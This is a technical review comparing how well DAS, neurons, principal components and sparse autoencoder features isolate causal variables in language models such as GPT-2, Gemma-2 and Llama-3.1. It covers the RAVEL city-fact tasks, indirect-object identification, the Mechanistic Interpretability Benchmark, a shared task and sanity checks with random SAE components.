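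Multi-task DAS leads because of its isolation score. Ordinary DAS changed the target attribute more often, but it also changed other attributes. When it swapped the continent, the timezone changed 62% of the time, partly because timezone names such as "America/Chicago" usually begin with the name of a continent. Adding prompts about the other attributes to the training raised the isolation score on cities from 51% to 90%, but lowered the cause score by 16 points. Even so, no supervised method could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, and all five had difficulty with the same pairs. This suggests that the model itself entangles these attributes, in which case no choice of features would get a perfect score.

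Supervision did not always help either. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS changed the target 9% of the time and had an isolation score of 90%, so it too did almost nothing. Its score there, 49.5%, was slightly below ordinary DAS's 51.8%. Nearly every verb has its own definition and past tense, and a subspace fitted to some verbs apparently doesn't work on others. Multi-task DAS's average of 60.1% therefore combines success on cities (73.4%) with failure on verbs.

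### Four open SAEs against neurons

Chaudhary and Geiger used a learned mask for both neurons and SAE features, which makes theirs the fairer test of the two. They tested GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on only two attributes, a city's country and its continent. GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so they put five solved examples in every prompt and kept only the 40 cities that the model got right and whose names are a single token.

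Chaudhary and Geiger tested four publicly available SAEs. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design. OpenAI's is a top-k SAE, which keeps only the *k* largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. Apollo trained its two SAEs "end-to-end", with an objective that also penalises changes in GPT-2's output when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. It trained one of the two to preserve the hidden vectors in later layers as well. As an upper reference, Chaudhary and Geiger trained DAS together with a mask.

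These are the disentanglement scores at the two layers for which they report full results:

| Features | Layer 1, change country (%) | Layer 1, change continent (%) | Layer 5, change country (%) | Layer 5, change continent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | about 40 |
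| Apollo SAE, end-to-end and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | about 40 |

The pattern held at the other layers tested. The Bloom and Apollo SAEs stayed below neurons at every layer, while the OpenAI SAE roughly matched neurons at about 70%. DAS stayed near 95% for the first seven layers and then declined, because the model moves information about the city to later token positions. With 40 cities and one training run per condition, the gaps of two or three points between neurons and the OpenAI SAE are weak evidence of a real difference.

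The tied scores may make both methods look better than they are. The neuron mask for the country, which swaps most of the vector at layer 1, changed the country 96% of the time but kept the continent only 46% of the time. The mask for the continent, which swaps little, kept the country 97% of the time but produced the intended continent only 48% of the time. Swapping everything in the first case and nothing in the second would give roughly the same results.

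Suppose a share *p* of the city pairs lie on the same continent. When the country is the target, swapping the whole vector always gives the right country but gives the right continent only for those pairs. Swapping nothing gives the same two accuracies when the continent is the target. Both swaps therefore score (100% + *p*)/2. A *p* a little under one half is plausible for 40 well-known cities that include many in Europe and North America, and it would make the score about 73%. The neurons scored 71% to 73%, and the OpenAI SAE scored 70% to 73% with a similar split between its two accuracies. It is therefore quite possible that neither separated country from continent at all.

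DAS clearly separated a city's country from its continent. When it targeted the country, it changed the country 94% of the time and preserved the continent 93% of the time. It did this while swapping about 76% of the vector's rotated coordinates, so the size of the swap can't explain the neurons' weaker results. GPT-2 small has directions that separate the two facts, but neither the neuron axes nor the features of these sparse autoencoders line up with them.

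The Bloom SAE's poor reconstruction at layer 1 probably explains much of its shortfall, since reconstruction alone cut the model's accuracy by about half. After a swap at that layer, the model gave the intended country 49% to 52% of the time. At layer 5, reconstruction reduced accuracy less, and the SAE's score was about 20 points higher.

Reconstruction quality also varied a lot by layer. With the OpenAI SAE, the model kept between 70% and 98% of its accuracy across the first eleven layers, with the low point at layer 7. With the Bloom SAE, accuracy at layer 10 fell to 23% for countries and 3% for continents. Two results for the Apollo SAE that also preserves later layers are hard to reconcile. Its layer-1 reconstructions removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of these cities, yet swapping its features produced the intended country 86% of the time. Such a high figure should not have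 been possible if the swaps also passed through the reconstruction, so the scores for that SAE deserve little weight.

### A supervised dictionary for indirect objects

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) chose a task whose mechanism in GPT-2 small was already fairly well understood. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a few groups of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Some heads detect the repeated name and where it occurs. Others use this information to direct the final heads' attention away from John, so that they copy Mary to the output.

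Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues used them to build a dictionary with one feature for every value of every attribute. They needed no gradient descent. The feature for "the indirect object is *x*" in a head's output **a** is just a difference of averages over prompts *p*:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}(p) \mid \mathrm{IO}(p)=x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}(p)\big]$$

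This works if the head's output is roughly a sum of one contribution per attribute and the attributes vary independently. The subject and word order then vary among sentences with Mary as the indirect object just as they do in the whole dataset, so their average contributions are the same in both terms and cancel. This leaves what is specific to Mary. If a head's output doesn't linearly encode an attribute, the features for that attribute shrink to zero as the data grows.

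The dictionary rebuilds a vector by adding the three relevant features to the overall average. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's feature and adds Anna's:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Anna}}$$

An edit counts as correct if the model predicts the same token as it does with the real vector from the sentence about Anna. In the 2024 version, these edits agreed with the real swap more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the subject's name. There, leaving the vector unedited often gave the same prediction, so the test could show little. Fitting these features, unlike fitting DAS, doesn't use the model's output, so it is harder to attribute their success to a search for whatever changes the output.

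Makelov and colleagues then ran three tests on SAEs, with the supervised dictionary as the reference instead of neurons. The first test checks whether the whole reconstruction is sufficient and necessary for the task. It is *sufficient* if the model still does the task when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. It is *necessary* if the model fails when the experimenter removes the reconstruction and leaves only the average vector plus the reconstruction error. Performance is measured by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model, corresponding to odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name.

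The second test is control. Given a base and a counterfactual sentence that differ in one attribute, a greedy search picks at most *k* SAE features to remove or add:

$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k}\ \Big\| \mathbf{a}_b - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(b)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(c)\,\mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{a}_c \Big\|$$

*R* contains features active on the base and *A* contains features active on the counterfactual. The search chooses features separately for each pair of sentences, whereas a learned mask must use the same features for every pair. This is deliberately lenient, since an SAE can pass even if it represents Mary with different features in different contexts.

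This test is almost too lenient. The two sentences differ only in the attribute to be changed, so replacing the entire vector would give a perfect edit without separating anything. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the edit removes. In the two-variable example from the previous section, suppose both variables are on and the edit should turn off *X*. With the dictionary that has a merged latent for "both *X* and *Y*", the search can remove "both" and add "*Y* only". This gives exactly the right vector but removes 100% of the reconstruction, compared with 50% for a dictionary that has separate latents for *X* and *Y*.

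The third test is whether SAE features have readable meanings. A feature gets a label such as "the indirect object is Mary" if it fires on nearly all the sentences that fit the label and on few others. The score is F1, which combines both requirements into one number.

The first results, all with standard SAEs, showed poor control over the model. Editing features in SAEs trained only on sentences from this task could change the word order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it took more feature changes than with the supervised dictionary. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took edits to 32 or more features to get any clear effect, and these edits sometimes removed almost the whole reconstruction. Many features in both kinds of SAE had clear labels that fitted the known roles of the heads, so readable features again did not ensure good control.

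Two failures stood out, one of which Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. One head in layer 10 holds both names, and both affect the output about equally, but the indirect object's features are slightly larger. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs found a reasonably good feature for up to 85% of the indirect objects but at most 10% of the subjects. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object features, the SAEs found more of the subjects. A feature's size in the hidden vector therefore affected whether the SAEs learned it, even when causal importance was about equal.

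The other failure is over-splitting. The SAEs spread a binary property, which name comes first, over ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Different training runs found similar splits, so random noise can't fully explain them. Makelov and colleagues also built a toy model with two clusters of data. In it, an SAE with many suitably chosen random features gets a lower loss than one with exactly two ideal features, so better training on the same objective would not fix the over-splitting.

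Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reached a different conclusion in the conference version, published under the same title. They added gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, and top-k SAEs. When each edit changed only two features, both types were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially the top-k SAEs. Standard SAEs remained clearly worse.

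This is the best result for SAEs in the three studies, but the successful SAEs had trained only on sentences from this task. The top-k SAEs also had exactly three active features per vector, chosen to match the three attributes. An SAE for general use has neither advantage. A small extra experiment by Makelov and colleagues suggests that these advantages matter. They trained top-k SAEs on the full training data of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, then tested them on sentences about a child who loves both an animal and a sport. Supervised features changed the animal to the intended one in 73% of cases, comparing only the animals' probabilities, while accuracy on the sport stayed at 83%. Changing up to eight SAE features did not achieve the full effect. The model and task also differed, so the training data may not be the only reason.

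In another extra task, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two features of a standard SAE trained on this task gave the same prediction as the real swap 90% of the time, compared with 38% without any intervention. Standard SAEs therefore worked here, although they failed on the task with more attributes to keep apart.

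### Were the early autoencoders simply too weak?

An experiment on a single task can establish whether separable directions exist for the attributes it tests. DAS found them for country and continent in GPT-2 small, and simple averages found them for indirect objects. An SAE dictionary that contained those directions could have matched these scores, so success was possible. It is harder to generalise from an SAE's failure, because each task tests only a handful of attributes chosen by people, out of the thousands of features in a dictionary, and a small model may represent those attributes badly. Makelov and colleagues warn that such a task may therefore be an unfair test of an SAE.

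One can also reasonably object that the SAEs were poor. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs of a standard design on 100,000 sentences per entity type. The 2024 experiments on indirect objects also used standard SAEs, with little tuning. Top-k SAEs did best in the two studies that compared several designs.

*SAEBench*, a more recent comparison, includes over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Each was trained on 500 million tokens, 5,000 times as many examples as one of Huang and colleagues' SAEs saw in a pass through its data. The main results come from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. *SAEBench*'s RAVEL score is again the average of cause and isolation, and a learned mask chooses the features.

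The standard ReLU design came last of the seven on this score, which supports the objection. The Matryoshka SAE came first. It learns nested dictionaries, so a small set of features must reconstruct the vector reasonably well before larger sets add detail, which discourages it from splitting a general concept into many narrow ones. However, it was slightly worse than top-k SAEs at reconstructing vectors for a given sparsity, the measure by which researchers had mostly judged new designs. The SAEs of 2024 were therefore weak partly because their makers were optimising for reconstruction at a given sparsity.

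Sparsity itself also seems to lower RAVEL scores, which were best with more than 400 features active per token. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200, the range where features are easiest to interpret. *SAEBench* suggests that a tight limit on active features forces several concepts into one feature. The same incentive favoured the merged "both" latent in the two-variable example. If this explanation is right, raising the score by allowing more active features means giving up some of what made SAE features attractive for explaining models.

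These results don't show that the newer SAEs beat neurons, because the *SAEBench* ranking compares SAEs with one another. Its scores on Gemma also can't be compared with those on Llama-2 or GPT-2, since the models differ and have learned different facts. *SAEBench* reports that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks. Answering the objection requires testing newer SAEs, neurons and DAS on the same model, with the same mask and input pairs. Mueller and colleagues later used RAVEL this way in their larger benchmark.

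## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: five tasks, one scoring rule

The causal-variable track of *MIB* covers five tasks: two sets of multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, indirect object identification, and facts about cities. Mueller and colleagues chose addition and indirect object identification because researchers had already studied them heavily, and the multiple-choice questions because they had received less study. *MIB* scores every task except indirect object identification by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

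One test uses grade-school science questions with four options. The aim is to change only the position Gemma-2 takes its answer from. Averaged over the model's layers, this worked 76% of the time with DAS, 63% with a mask over neurons, 54% with a mask over SAE features and 43% with a swap of the whole vector. The methods rank in the same order in most of the other results. But the gap between neurons and SAE features varies a lot by task, and on one task some scores are no higher than they would be if nothing were swapped.

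### Models, features and scores

This track uses four open models: Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) for most of the tasks, the much smaller Qwen-2.5 for one set of multiple-choice questions, and GPT-2 small for only the indirect-object task. Only Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 have SAE results. Their SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections from 2024 that were not made with these tasks in mind. Most people would use SAEs this way in practice, and it is harder than the setting in which Makelov and colleagues got good results, where the SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task. The collections also predate some newer designs, so the benchmark doesn't cover Matryoshka SAEs, the best design on *SAEBench*'s version of the city test.

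Mueller and colleagues use the same type of learned mask to select among neurons, principal components and SAE features. During a swap, they keep the SAE's reconstruction error at its base value. Their simplest baseline is to swap the whole hidden vector.

At each layer, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests a method at a few token positions and keeps the highest score. For multiple-choice questions, these positions are the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option. The benchmark then reports the mean over all layers and, in brackets, the score at the best layer. A high best-layer score means the method works somewhere in the model. The mean also depends on how many layers the method works in, and it includes early layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet.

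| Task | Causal variables | Models | Training examples | Directions given to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC, easy set) | Position of the right option; its letter | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | about 9,000 | 16 for the position; half the vector for the letter |
| Colour questions (MCQA) | Same | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 | about 300 | Same |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | about 30,000 | 16 |
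| City facts (RAVEL) | Continent, country, language | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | about 30,000 | An eighth of the vector |
| Indirect objects | Name and position of the subject | GPT-2 small | about 30,000 | 32 |

The benchmark excludes examples that the model gets wrong, which affects some models more than others. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of the additions right, while Gemma-2 gets only 65%. On the science questions, Llama-3.1 gets 93% right and Gemma-2 gets 79%.

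### The hypotheses and their input pairs

The colour questions include the information needed to answer them. One prompt contains the statement that salmon meat is pink, a question about its colour and four options: A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for pink. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right option (fourth) and then looks up the letter there (D). The algorithm is the same for the science questions, except that the answer must come from the model's training rather than the prompt.

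The most informative pairs change both the order of the options and their letters, so the model's output shows what a swap changed. The counterfactual might list E for gray, Z for black, F for pink and L for white, so the right answer is F, in third place. If a swap moves only the position into the base run, the model should output C, the third letter of the base prompt. If it moves the letter, the model should output F. If it does nothing, the model still outputs D.

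Other pairs change only the order or only the letters, and are less informative. When only the order changes, swapping the position should give the same output as swapping the letter. Swapping the position should have no effect when only the letters change.

Mueller and colleagues find strong evidence for this algorithm. In Gemma-2, the position appears first at the token of the correct letter and then, in the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt. The answer letter appears in later layers, as expected if the model uses the position to look it up.

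For addition, half of the counterfactuals are random sums, which change the carry about half the time. The rest change the carry and keep as much else as possible the same. For the base 17 + 75 = 92, for example, the counterfactual is 11 + 71 = 82. The numbers being added have the same tens digits and both answers end in 2, but only the base has a carry. Removing the carry from the base gives 82.

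But 82 is also the answer to the counterfactual, so a swap that copies the whole answer, or just its first digit, would pass this test without changing any carry. Only the random sums can detect such a swap.

The city task uses three of RAVEL's attributes. Half the base prompts are about the attribute that the swap should change, and the other half are about one that should stay the same. A single score therefore covers both changing the target attribute and preserving the rest, which Huang and colleagues scored separately. The counterfactual is either a question about a different attribute or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions a city. In both cases, copying the counterfactual's next word into the base run would give the wrong answer. The Wikipedia sentences were harder because they don't prompt for any attribute.

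### What a useless swap would score

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The right baseline depends on the variable and follows from how the pairs are built. The figures below assume that each kind of pair has equal weight.

| Variable | Swap that changes nothing (%) | Swap that changes everything (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | about 0 | 100 |
| Answer position | 33 | 33 |
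| Carry | 25 | about 50 |
| City attribute | 50 or more | 50 or more |

For multiple choice and addition, "everything" means the counterfactual's complete answer. For cities, it means all the facts about the city.

A method can get a perfect score on the answer letter without separating it from other information. At the last layer, the model picks the next word using only the vector at the last token, so swapping that whole vector produces the counterfactual's answer, as the test requires. The best-layer score for this variable is therefore close to meaningless. The layer mean is more useful because in earlier layers a method has to separate the letter from other information.

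For a city attribute, a swap that does nothing gets half the cases right, as in Huang and colleagues' scoring, plus those in which the two cities share the target attribute. Two cities share a continent more often than a country, which may be one reason continents have the highest scores.

### Results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1

These are the IIA scores in percent, with the best layer in brackets:

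| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: answer letter | Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Science: answer position | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
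| Colours: answer letter | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colours: answer position | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Addition: carry | Gemma-2 | 56 (69) | 42 (56) | 39 (56) | 42 (56) | 27 (34) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
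| City: continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

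Averaging the layer means over all 16 rows gives 73 for DAS, 65 for neurons, 58 for both SAE features and principal components, and 50 for the whole vector. The tasks are very different, so only the order and rough spacing of these averages are very informative.

### Neurons against SAE features

Averaged over layers, neurons beat SAE features in 15 of the 16 rows and tie in the other, the carry variable in Gemma-2. The average lead is 6.8 points. This pattern is too consistent to be an accident, although the 16 rows are far from independent, because they cover only two models and two SAE collections, and both multiple-choice tasks test the same variables.

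Most of the neurons' lead over SAE features comes from multiple choice, where it averages about 10 points. On city facts the lead is only 1 to 4 points. For a city's country, SAE features score 49 and 50 and neurons score 53, although a swap that does nothing should score at least 50. The country results are weak evidence about which features are better, because neither method achieved much on average.

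According to the project page for *MIB*, SAE features are no better than neurons except for a city's continent in Gemma-2. In the table, this exception holds only at the best layer, where SAE features score 72 and neurons score 71. SAE features also lead by one point there for language. I wouldn't draw a conclusion from a one-point lead, and neurons have the higher average across layers for both attributes.

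In all eight rows of the multiple-choice results, a mask over SAE features at the best layer scores lower than swapping the whole vector. For the position of the answer to a colour question in Gemma-2, the SAE mask scores 65 and the whole vector scores 77. Neuron masks beat the whole vector on the answer's position and come within a point of it on the answer's letter.

A poor choice of directions in the dictionary can't fully explain this. If an SAE reconstructed the vector perfectly, a mask that selected every feature would swap the whole vector and match the full-vector score, however badly the individual features fitted the task. So either the SAE has lost information that the task needs, and that information stays at its base value, or training failed to find a good mask. Both seem plausible. Mueller and colleagues don't report a run that swaps every SAE feature, which would help distinguish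 these explanations.

Learning a mask to select features may put SAE features at a disadvantage. A neuron has some value on every input, so every training pair helps a little to train its mask entry. Most SAE features are off on any given token. If a feature is off on both the base and the counterfactual input, swapping it does nothing and its mask entry gets no gradient. A feature that matters for a few test questions may therefore have had little effect during training. This would be a weakness of the selection method on small datasets more than of the features, though using the features requires some way to select them.

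Principal components show more directly that the selection can go wrong. They score 47 and 48 on a city's country, slightly below the 50 that an empty mask should guarantee. In Gemma-2, they score 57 on the letter in colour questions, below the 61 for the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 questions are too few for principal component analysis. That makes sense, because a few hundred hidden vectors can't reveal the main directions of variation in a space with thousands of dimensions. The science questions provide far more data, and there principal components do about as well as neurons, and slightly better on the position.

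The project page describes SAEs as high-variance, sometimes close to the best methods and sometimes close to the worst. For example, Llama-3.1's SAE features reach 99 at the best layer for the letter in colour questions, one point behind DAS. For the country in Gemma-2, SAE features and the whole vector have the same average score across layers. An SAE user who doesn't already know the right answer would have trouble distinguishing these cases.

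### The lead of DAS

DAS has the highest layer mean in every row, averaging 8 points above neurons and 15 above SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions at an angle to the axes are generally better units than single coordinates.

The answer position gives the best evidence for this. DAS had only 16 directions for that variable, so it couldn't win by swapping most of the vector, but it still beat neurons by 5 to 14 points and SAE features by 19 to 26. The gap between DAS and SAE features is just as wide at the best layer, where DAS scores 84 to 93 and SAE features score 65 to 70. So there is a small subspace that changes the position without changing the letters, and the masks over SAE features did not isolate anything equivalent.

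For the answer letter, however, neurons' best-layer scores match those of DAS in one row and beat them by up to 5 points in the other three. But swapping the whole vector scores 100 in all four rows. Neurons won because a neuron mask can select every coordinate, whereas DAS was limited to half the vector.

Fixing the number of directions therefore both helps and hurts DAS. Mueller and colleagues set it to half the vector's dimensions for the answer letter, reasoning that token embeddings occupy a higher-dimensional space, and to one eighth for cities, following Huang and colleagues' experiments. These are sensible guesses, but they build human knowledge about each variable into DAS and not into the masks. The masks had a different advantage, since their size was not fixed in advance.

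For Qwen-2.5, which has no SAE results, the average difference between DAS and neurons is even larger. On the answer letter, DAS averages 86 and neurons 46, though at the best layer they score 95 and 94. On the answer's position, DAS averages 78 and neurons 60, and at the best layer every method, even using the whole vector, scores 99 or 100. At some layer, the vector at one token apparently holds the answer's position and little else that matters, so isolating the position doesn't require special features.

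### Why the carry is hard to find

No method does well on the carry. A swap that merely copies the counterfactual's answer would get about 50, since it passes the pairs where only the carry differs and fails almost all of the random ones. Neurons, principal components and SAE features reach only 55 to 58 at the best layer, and DAS reaches 65 in Llama-3.1 and 69 in Gemma-2.

Mueller and colleagues find only faint signs of success and offer two explanations. The models may have no carry variable because they add in some other way. Or they may have one but represent it non-linearly, for example in an "onion" representation, which separates items by magnitude instead of direction. None of the featurizers in the benchmark could isolate a variable stored that way.

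If the carry doesn't exist, these rows don't show which units are best, and DAS leads neurons by 7 to 14 points only because it better fits something that correlates with the carry, such as the tens digit of the answer. If the carry exists in a non-linear form, linear directions are the wrong unit for it, which would be evidence against both SAE features and DAS.

Llama-3.1 treats a number such as 92 as a single token, while Gemma-2 produces it digit by digit. For Gemma-2, the experimenters therefore let the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has digits and require all of them to match. The two models' scores are similar despite this difference.

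### Indirect objects: a different score

In this task, the experimenters intervene on the four attention heads in GPT-2 small that make the model less likely to predict the repeated name. In one example sentence, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and Nick then offers a nail to someone. The heads carry information about both the repeated name (Nick) and its position (first of the two names).

Because the two signals add up, Mueller and colleagues predict a number instead of a word. The number is the model's preference for the indirect object over the subject, measured as a difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities:

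$$\text{preference} = 0.069 + 2.018\,P + 0.687\,T$$

*P* is 1 if the position signal matches the sentence and −1 if the swap has reversed it, and *T* is defined the same way for the name signal. With no swap, the formula predicts a preference of about 2.77 for "John". Reversing only the name signal lowers it to 1.40. Reversing only the position signal gives −1.26, so the model should prefer "Nick". Reversing both gives −2.64.

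The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better:

| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Mueller and colleagues tested whole heads by trying every way of assigning the variables to subsets of the four heads. They assigned the position to three heads, which worked best, and the name to the fourth. Some assignments were far worse, with errors up to 12. Choosing the right heads matters much more than choosing features inside them. DAS has a small advantage on the name and practically none on the position.

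An error of 2.1 is also large for this scale, because it means the prediction is typically off by about 1.4, as much as the effect of reversing the name. Some of this error probably comes from ordinary variation between sentences, which no choice of features could remove.

Some pairs may also be mislabeled. The appendix describes replacing the second "Nick" with "John" as changing the name but keeping the position. In the example sentence, this also changes the position of the repeated name, because John comes second in the opening clause. Swapping the two names throughout would change only the name. If the experiments used these labels, some of the predictions were wrong for every method, so I'd treat these scores as weak evidence in either direction.

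No SAE took part in this task, so the benchmark neither confirms nor contradicts what Makelov and colleagues found for SAEs on indirect objects.

### How much tuning and data the methods had

Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good training settings for any method, and they expect others can improve on these scores. They used the same learning rate for every task except the indirect object task.

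The methods got only about 40 training updates on the colour questions (eight passes through 300 examples in batches of 64), compared with several hundred on the science questions. DAS still did well on the colour questions, which is surprising with so little data, because choosing half the directions of a vector in Llama-3.1 means fitting about four million numbers. A fit that flexible could easily have memorised the training pairs and failed on new questions, but DAS's layer means for the letter were 94 and 95 on held-out questions.

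The test data for colour questions was small too, with 50 questions in each test set. Gemma-2 answers only 70% of them correctly when the options have random letters, so about 35 remain for those pairs. One question therefore changes the score at a single layer by about three points. The results have no error bars, so small best-layer differences on this task aren't meaningful. The layer means average over many more swaps, but these swaps use the same few questions.

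These weaknesses make the exact gaps unreliable. They cast less doubt on the order of the methods, because SAE features also rank below neurons and DAS on the science task, which has over a thousand test questions.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Mueller and colleagues set up a public leaderboard to attract better methods. Entrants to the causal-variable track submit a featurizer, its inverse and code that picks the tokens, and the organisers test these on hidden data. The BlackboxNLP workshop then ran a competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal-variable track, submitting two variants of DAS.

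The "non-linear" variant adds a small network at the step where DAS mixes the features of the two inputs:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{GELU}(W_u\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \tanh(W_d\,\mathbf{z})$$

The matrix *W*ᵤ expands the features **x**, GELU (a smooth version of ReLU) acts on each number, *W*_d shrinks the result back, and tanh squeezes every value between −1 and 1. The "orthogonal" variant drops the two matrices and keeps only the tanh.

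| Variable | Model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City: country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City: language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Addition: carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Colours: answer letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Colours: answer position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
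| Colours: answer letter | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Colours: answer position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

Arad and colleagues describe significant gains over DAS across tasks and models. The city facts results clearly support this, with layer means 8 to 12 points higher. The gains on colour questions are between zero and four points, and there is no gain on the arithmetic carry. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2, the science questions or indirect objects.

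On city facts in Llama-3.1, DAS beat SAE features by an average of 9 points in the original table, but with the orthogonal variant the gap is 19 points. DAS had therefore been well short of what a supervised method could do, which makes it less likely that the original gap was small because the model itself entangles the attributes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody put the same effort into improving the SAE masks.

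The contribution of the non-linearity is less clear. The simple variant did about as well as the one with the extra network, so most of the benefit doesn't come from a more powerful featurizer. Arad and colleagues write that the extra network is active only during training. If the final test uses an ordinary swap along linear directions, the new methods mainly found better directions of the kind DAS was already looking for. The organisers want further checks that the model uses the learned features as variables, because a sufficiently flexible non-linear featurizer can find variables that aren't there.

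Their account also gives reason for caution about the carry results in Gemma-2, because its baseline scores differ from those in the conference version of *MIB*. It lists 31 for DAS, 33 for neurons and 32 for SAE features, while the conference version lists 56, 42 and 42. DAS is well ahead of the other two methods in the conference version but slightly behind them in their account. Neither submission attempted the carry in Gemma-2, and in Llama-3.1 the orthogonal variant did no better on it than DAS.

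## Checks with random components and known answers

The comparisons so far assume that an SAE with better features gets a higher score. Researchers have recently checked this in two ways. They built SAEs with deliberately bad features and scored them like any others. They also trained SAEs on artificial data, where they chose the true features and could look for them afterwards. Among causal scores, they examined RAVEL's most closely. It averages how often a swap changes the targeted fact about a city and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged.

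### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in the usual way, except that they restricted one part to random values. They did this in three ways:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training. Only the encoder learns, so training decides when each latent fires but not what it adds to the vector.
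- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine which inputs activate a latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the latents' directions.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but only a little. If a direction's cosine similarity with its starting point drops below 0.8, the training procedure pulls it back.

If the score rewards real features, all three should do much worse than a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tested this mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. They used several designs, including BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents per token, averaged over three runs:

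| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma layer 12 | RAVEL, Gemma layer 12 | RAVEL, Gemma layer 19 | RAVEL, Llama-3-8B layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

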